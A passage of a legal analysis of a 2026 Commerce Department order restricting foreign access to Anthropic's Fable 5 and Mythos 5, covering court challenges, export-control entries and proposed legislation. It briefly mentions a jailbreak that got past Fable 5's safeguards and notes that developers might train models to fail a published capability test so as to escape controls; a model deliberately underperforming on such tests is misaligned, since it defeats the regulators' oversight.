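Showing that the government's evidence was weak would not be enough to overturn the order either. Changji complained that Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its regulations require for a listing. The court declined to examine the facts or the explanation. A court that followed this decision would not ask how likely it was that foreign military intelligence would get access to Fable 5.

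The Remote Access Security Act would not help a challenger much either. Changji also relied on a pending bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to the list of threats. The court replied that the bill might simply settle the dispute, and that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command.

The missing identification process is a better argument because section 4817 of the statute itself requires that process. Commerce could borrow the court's reasoning from Changji's case and argue that section 4817 does not expressly forbid an earlier letter, while section 4813(a)(16) allows one. A challenger could respond by citing FedEx's case, in which the D.C. Circuit acknowledged an earlier ruling that a court hearing an ultra vires claim can uphold an agency's action only for reasons the agency gave at the time. Commerce might therefore have to defend the order on the two grounds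 Lutnick cited.

Courts have also become less deferential to agencies. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) considers this especially worrying for agencies that rely on broad terms, as BIS does when it cites "national security" to put companies on the Entity List. But the Court based its decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, from which ECRA is exempt. The appeals court had also described ultra vires review as more favourable to the agency than *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* may not change much here.

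### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, the legal software company with Canadian developers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it claimed the order exceeded three statutes:

- **ECRA.** Legion argued that giving customers access to a hosted model is not a release, and that no existing export classification covers such access.
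- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).** This law gives the President economic powers in national emergencies. Published accounts of Lutnick's letter do not cite it, so the claim probably concerned IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which Legion also raised.
- **The APA.** Section 4821 would have been a serious obstacle to this claim.

Legion also had to show that the government had caused its losses. Commerce could have blamed Anthropic, since the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. According to the complaint, quoted by TechRadar, Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied "under threat of enforcement consequences". The Canadian developers strengthened Legion's case because the order directly covered their access.

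The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI advances too fast for a company that falls behind to catch up. The government could have answered that Legion still had Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models.

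Anthropic, which was negotiating with Commerce at the time, did not join the suit. When reporters asked about the case, it referred them to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's published analysis of the order comes from an interested party.

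### Why a withdrawn order is hard to challenge

Federal courts decide only live disputes. An ultra vires claim, which argues that an agency exceeded its legal authority, can lead to an order against the agency but not to compensation for past losses, so there was little left for a judge to block after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

An earlier export case ended the same way. The State Department had adopted a policy of refusing licences to a weapons company, U.S. Ordnance, which sued and lost in the district court. The department ended the policy while the company's appeal was pending, so the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the district court's decision in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007). The court did not decide whether the company could use the APA to challenge a licence refusal under the arms export law.

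A court can continue to hear a case after the government voluntarily withdraws the challenged action, if the government might repeat it. U.S. Ordnance could not use this exception because it had no evidence that the department would repeat its actions. Legion would have had such evidence, because Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court also made it harder for the government to end a case this way. It let an American continue his suit over the no-fly list after the government had removed his name, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons.

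Legion might therefore have been able to continue, but it would have had to pay lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected it. Anthropic had even less reason to sue, since it wanted the government's cooperation on future releases.

### Are a model's answers "informational materials"?

An ultra vires claim needs a clear statutory prohibition, and ECRA contains one. Under section 4817(b)(4)(A), the Secretary "may not control" technology described in section 1702(b) of IEEPA. Section 4813(b) applies a similar ban to all of Commerce's export control powers under ECRA. Harvard Law Review calls the exemption for informational materials a limit that the EAR lack, but these two provisions incorporate that exemption into ECRA, which authorizes the EAR.

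The exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, covers "information or informational materials" in any format, such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Legion sued in the same court where a judge had relied on the amendment in 2020 to block a ban on new TikTok downloads. In that case, the government argued that it was regulating business transactions rather than users' videos. President Biden revoked the ban before the appeals court ruled.

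The argument for applying the exemption to Fable 5 starts with the model's answers. An American can post a handbook on contract law to Toronto without a licence, and a model's explanation of the same law is also text that someone reads. Commerce's own position may help the challenger, because Commerce has to call an answer information in order to control it as technology, and the exemption protects information.

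Commerce can reply that if all information were exempt, it could not control even the blueprints for a missile part, because ECRA defines technology as information. The Berman Amendment also excludes exports that were controlled for national security reasons under the 1979 export law. Congress repealed most of that law when it passed ECRA, so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion now covers ECRA's controls.

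The exemption is also hard to invoke because the Treasury's sanctions rules limit it to materials that already exist. Fable 5 writes its answer only after the customer asks, so using it is more like hiring a consultant than buying a book. The weights fit the exemption even less well, since nobody reads them for their ideas.

The argument is therefore strongest for ordinary answers, such as contract summaries, and weakest for the weights and working attack code. The June order restricted all of these. Even for ordinary answers, a challenger would have to persuade a judge that they are so obviously informational materials that Commerce exceeded a clear limit on its authority, and no settled law establishes that.

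### Is a hosted model protected speech?

Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, and courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking them unless Congress was explicit. The most familiar precedents on free speech and export controls come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed an export licence. He sued, arguing that the program was a form of academic expression, and a district court agreed (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him. By then the EAR governed encryption, and the panel held that their licensing scheme for source code was a prior restraint (a requirement to get the government's permission before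 speaking) that gave officials too much discretion and had too few safeguards. The panel did not extend this protection to object code. Its decision is not binding because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

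Hosted access is different from publishing code. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their programs, while Anthropic keeps its model's weights secret. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, because weights instruct a machine and people do not discuss them number by number. On this view, the encryption cases would help a researcher who wants to publish a training algorithm more than a company selling access to a finished model.

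People do read the model's answers, however. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that someone produces with a language model as that person's own speech. The First Amendment also protects an audience's right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists. This argument is harder to use against the June order, which as written did not restrict Americans in the United States. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, so a Canadian living in Seattle would be a better plaintiff than one living in Toronto.

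If the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher would treat a licence requirement for API access as an "administrative prior restraint". The government would then have to set clear standards, decide promptly and justify any refusal, and a court would have to be able to review that refusal. The June order would be hard to defend under these conditions, because section 744.22 has no criteria for an unacceptable risk and its presumption of denial requires the applicant to justify approval.

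The government could answer that it was regulating what the model does, not the ideas it expresses. Courts can relax these requirements for content-neutral rules, and since Bernstein's case they have often upheld software restrictions for this reason. In 2008, for example, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, and the judge let the prosecution continue.

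Commerce might win even under the strictest test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But that ban applied only to groups the government had named, while the June order restricted every foreigner's use of Fable 5 for any purpose, including harmless conversations. To defend such a broad restriction, the government would need to explain why stricter filters or checks on suspicious accounts would not have been enough.

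Anthropic could make another free-speech claim, arguing that the order punished it for its position in the Pentagon dispute. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *US judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting for now* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, citing concerns about retaliation and due process. That ruling concerned another department's decision under a different law. Rozenshtein calls the Pentagon's action "legally dubious" but considers the legal framework for the export order more plausible. Anthropic would need evidence that Lutnick had a retaliatory motive, and Commerce could point to Amazon's warning as a separate reason for the order.

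### Notice, reasons and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, so a company must first show that it had a protected interest. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Mark and Scher see little due-process risk in a licensing system for AI models, but they advise the government to define what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. Anthropic had already released both models and was serving paying customers, so it would have a stronger claim than a company applying to release a new model.

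The best precedent for Anthropic is *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), decided by the same appeals court as the FedEx and Changji cases. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them for national security reasons. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The government should have told Ralls about the proposed decision, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal classified evidence.

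Anthropic could complain that it received only verbal evidence, and Commerce would reply that Amodei had argued the company's case before the letter arrived. In a real emergency, the government can also act first and hear objections later. Anthropic would then have to argue that it lacked a fair chance to respond during the following 18 days, even though its staff met Commerce officials within three days of the order.

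Even if Anthropic won, the court might only require Commerce to share its unclassified evidence and reconsider, while leaving the order in force. A claim that the order was too harsh would probably fail. FedEx made a similar argument against being held liable for violations it did not know about, and the district court rejected it because the rule had a rational connection to national security.

### What would a court need to see?

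The government's strongest argument is that judges should not second-guess officials about foreign threats. Officials have access to intelligence, and a judge who wrongly blocks a control may be unable to undo the damage. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in FedEx's case, writing that export controls "lie at the heart" of US security and foreign policy interests. It gave Commerce "substantial deference" on top of the already demanding standard for ultra vires claims.

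But Commerce had a stronger record in that case because it had interpreted its rule the same way for decades, and Congress had kept the rule in force when it passed ECRA. Commerce had no comparable history of treating the use of a hosted model as an export, and BIS's published opinions on cloud computing supported the opposite view.

A court could defer to Commerce's judgement about a risk only if Commerce had made that judgement. For section 744.22, the government could submit a sworn statement identifying who found an unacceptable risk of diversion, when they found it, and which military-intelligence users they had in mind. A judge can read any classified parts in private. For section 4817, the government would need records showing that the departments had identified the technology. Kessler testified that the order did not go through an interagency review, so those records would be hard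 to produce.

A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, federal restrictions on frontier models will have a lasting legal basis only if Congress clearly authorises them. Commerce could reply that it restricted two products of one company for 18 days, but it could not make that argument if it required licences for every frontier model.

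## What would a general rule for AI models look like?

The June 2026 order applied to only one company, so its rivals could keep serving foreign customers. Mayer Brown warns that the order left the rest of the AI and cloud industry unsure of its position. A general rule would apply to every developer whose models fit the same description.

Commerce has written a general rule for AI models once. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. BIS could write a new entry or use a faster, temporary listing. The government could also rely on developers to submit to testing voluntarily, or Congress could create a new regulator.

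### The control-list entry for model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual arithmetic steps). Developers had to count operations from fine-tuning as well as the original training, but not from collecting data.

The rule's technical notes show how to count training operations. In a simple network, each weight takes about six operations for each piece of training data, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with *N* weights and *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with one trillion weights trained on 15 trillion pieces of text takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion pieces of text, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the entry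 applies.

BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Developers decide how much to use before training starts, so they know early whether the rule will apply. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of models trained with less computation were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

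This measure is weak because it does not test what a model can do. A developer with better methods could train a dangerous hacking model below the threshold, while a harmless model trained inefficiently could exceed it. BIS accepted that better measures might become available.

The rule addressed one way around the threshold. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from another model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. The total for a small model trained mostly on a large closed model's answers would therefore include the operations used to train the large model.

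For this rule, BIS relied on its general powers under ECRA to keep a control list and require licences, and on the statute's exemption from ordinary notice and comment. Because it did not use section 4817, it did not have to identify an emerging technology. It also did not have to show that a particular foreign spy was about to obtain a particular model. It argued more generally that anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them, send them anywhere instantly and more easily remove the model's safeguards, and that the theft is almost impossible to reverse.

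BIS nevertheless gave more explanation and more time than Anthropic received in June. It published its reasons, described a year of study with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, and took comments for four months before exporters had to comply.

### Exemptions for open weights

The entry did not cover published weights. It also exempted models built on published weights, unless the further training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Reddie attributes the exemption to the difficulty of containing weights once they are public. BIS's stated reason was that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

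A second exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The threshold would rise as open models improved, without BIS having to amend the rule. This exemption would have ended the control automatically, whereas Section 4817 only tells officials to consider foreign development.

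The exemption might have mattered for Mythos 5 by December 2026, after UK AISI found the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. But the exemption compared models on a range of widely used benchmarks, not on hacking alone. It also depended on the number of training operations. A closed model trained with more operations than an efficient developer would need to match Kimi would have stayed on the list, even if it performed no better than Kimi.

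### How the entry treated foreign persons

The entry required a licence to send covered weights to any country. An exception let companies headquartered in 18 favoured places, such as Canada, Japan and Britain, receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. For most other recipients, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced with controlled American chips, so a French developer could need a US licence to send its own model to a Brazilian company.

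The exemption for deemed exports applied only if the employee's company had its headquarters in the United States or one of the favoured places. A Chinese engineer in California could have worked on the weights without a licence at Anthropic, but not at a company based in Beijing. The June order did not distinguish between employees by employer until Lutnick's exemption of June 26.

The rule did not cover hosted access. BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on using advanced models through apps and APIs. The agency wanted people around the world to benefit from the models while the weights stayed in secure places. Seventeen months later, Commerce treated the same kind of access as an export.

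### Was the entry still law in June 2026?

Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review write that the Trump administration had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but the entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick sent his letter.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not change the text of the EAR. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that some companies heard they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions, even though BIS had said it would abolish them. One speaker worried that BIS might someday punish a company for relying on a website notice and ignoring a published regulation.

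On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory review office a final rule meant to rescind parts of the framework. It withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in a May 12 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes repealing it. Commerce had told the GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The GAO also decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

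A month later, Anthropic formally needed a licence to export the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, if their training passed the threshold and no exemption applied. Anthropic does not appear to have published how much compute their training used. Commerce would have gained little by enforcing the entry, because it covered neither hosted access nor Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Commerce would still have needed a letter to restrict either.

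The entry also creates a problem for the letter's reliance on section 4817, one of its two legal grounds. Section 4817 applies only to technology that is not already a "critical technology" under the law on foreign investment. That law counts items on the control list as critical technologies if BIS controls them for regional stability, which was BIS's main stated reason for 4E091. If the entry covered the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce could not use section 4817 to put an interim control on them.

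Commerce could answer that its letter controlled the whole models, of which the weights are only a part, but it would then have to explain what other technology foreign users received. It could also argue that an entry it had publicly stopped enforcing no longer counted, though that is hard to reconcile with what it told the GAO. The problem does not affect the letter's other ground, section 744.22.

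BIS removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since then, the control list has had no entry for model weights.

### A temporary listing

BIS has a quicker way to list a product that fits no existing entry. In 2012 it created the 0Y521 series for items that give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The product group's letter replaces the Y, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. The Defense and State departments must agree to each listing, whereas Commerce's June order, by Kessler's account, had no interagency review.

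A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. After that, BIS can extend it only if the head of BIS determines that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither extends the listing nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

On January 6, 2020, BIS used the series for a kind of AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images. The listing covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition system, for that purpose. To fall within it, a program had to do four things:

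- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- adjust the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network to detect the object from those examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching patterns of rotation.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS decided applications case by case. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and the public had two months to comment.

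This precedent helps Commerce because it shows that BIS can control an AI product immediately through a published rule. Any company with such software could use the four conditions to work out whether it needed a licence. The listing also had an end date, unlike Lutnick's order.

The conditions were easy to write because the software did one job. They did not cover a program that did the same job without a graphical interface. Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, and nobody specially designed it to attack power stations. To list models like it, BIS would probably have to describe what they can do, for example by covering the weights of any model that can take over a specified simulated network without human help.

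Exporters would need a way to find out whether a model meets the description. If the listing relied on the NSA's classified benchmarks, a company would not know whether its model was covered unless the government told it the result. BIS could avoid this by publishing an approximate test, but developers might train their models to fail it and so escape the controls.

A temporary listing contains no exemption for foreign employees unless BIS writes one. Under the 2020 rule, a company needed a licence to show the source code to an Indian engineer in Texas. If BIS listed model weights as technology, a company would also need a licence to let that engineer work with them.

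The table compares these rules for a closed model that exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold and qualifies for no exemption. The middle column shows what would apply if BIS listed the weights as technology on the same terms as the 2020 software.

| Transaction | Licence needed under ECCN 4E091? | Under a temporary listing? | Under the June 2026 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto uses the model through a chat window | No | Probably not | Yes, as Commerce applied it |
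| An Indian engineer on a work visa handles the weights at an American developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Canadian company stores a copy of the weights in Toronto | No, if it meets the security conditions | No | Yes |
| A Brazilian company receives a copy of the weights | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Yes, decided case by case | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

Neither kind of listing would have cut off the customer in Toronto. To do that by a general rule, BIS would have to change what counts as an export or a release.

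### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that removed 4E091, is about remote use of advanced chips, although it looks at first like such a change. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they could not lawfully import.

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. That is about 760 high-end chips by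 the conversion that Perkins Coie used for the AI Diffusion Rule.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 such chips and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. If the American seller knows of the plan, it needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the data centre signs the Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, the data centre needs the licence, because the rule also covers later changes in use. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States.

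BIS did this without declaring that remote use is an export. The licence requirement applies to the chips, which do cross a border. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

If an American developer wanted to store a model's weights in a foreign data centre to serve customers nearby, BIS could allow the export on condition that the developer does not provide the model to military-intelligence users. That would give BIS some control over foreign use of the model, but a developer could avoid the condition by keeping its servers in the United States, because only the model's answers would then leave the country.

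The two kinds of access also create different risks. Someone who rents 2,000 chips can train their own model, choose its purpose and leave out the safeguards, while someone who uses Fable 5 can do none of this. Commerce can therefore infer little about the danger of access to Fable 5 from a rule written for chip rental.

The November rule treats foreign persons much as 4E091 did, based on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese engineer who works for an American company in Singapore does not count as a Chinese customer. The rule took effect on publication and gave the public 60 days to comment. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, so other parts of the government took a larger role than Kessler described for the June order.

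### Voluntary testing before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, disclaims mandatory licensing and relies instead on a voluntary framework under which the government can get up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The government can ask for access without having to prove anything, and the developer can refuse.

Early testing addresses some of the problems that made the June dispute difficult. Officials can examine a model before millions of people depend on it, and the developer can repair its safeguards without cutting off any users. The framework also does not need to sort users by nationality, because the tests concern only the model.

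But a test resolves little unless people have agreed which results should delay a release. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, yet it still clashed with Anthropic over Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had approved the release, and a written decision would at least have shown whether it had.

In July, Kessler warned that BIS had tools for companies that stayed outside the framework, which made the framework sound less voluntary. He presumably meant is-informed letters. Refusing to join a voluntary programme is not one of the grounds for a letter under section 744.22, so BIS would still have to find a risk that the model would reach foreign military intelligence. The threat could work anyway, because a company would have to obey a letter before contesting it and would find it hard to challenge in court.

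On September 29, six companies added a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

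The accord covers more developers than Lutnick's letter did, but only those that signed it. An auditor may be able to tell whether Anthropic investigates suspicious accounts as promised, which would be useful evidence about diversion. But the commitments do not require anyone to follow an auditor's judgment on the separate question of whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

### Three proposals in Congress

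By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate models, and let it block dangerous ones. They differ in when the government makes its decision and what information it has at that point.

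Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. This would give developers more freedom but could make a decision to block a model harder to predict, because companies would have no fixed standard to meet beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In June, by contrast, Fable 5 was already on sale, and the government had to act to stop it. Under an approval system, the developer can't release the model while the evidence is unclear or the regulator is slow to decide. BIS's licensing delays are a reason to worry about how long that could take. The advantage is that nobody loses a service they have come to rely on.

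The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Seeing a model during development should give them better evidence than a 30-day test or a competitor's phone call. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

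A developer's right to appeal would depend heavily on which statute Congress puts the new powers in. ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review would not cover decisions made under a separate statute, even if the regulator were in the same department as BIS. Courts could normally review those decisions unless Congress wrote a new exemption. A developer could then ask a judge to decide whether blocking its model was arbitrary or lacked evidence, which Anthropic could not have done in June.

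A power to block releases would also treat foreigners and Americans alike. That makes sense for a danger such as hacking, since American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can. But this power would not replace export controls on the weights, because a foreign intelligence service could still steal or buy a copy of an unreleased model.

Congress could instead pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's existing powers to foreigners' use of hosted items. This much shorter bill would fix the weakest part of Commerce's legal case. BIS would still make the decisions, and they would remain exempt from ordinary judicial review unless Congress changed that too.
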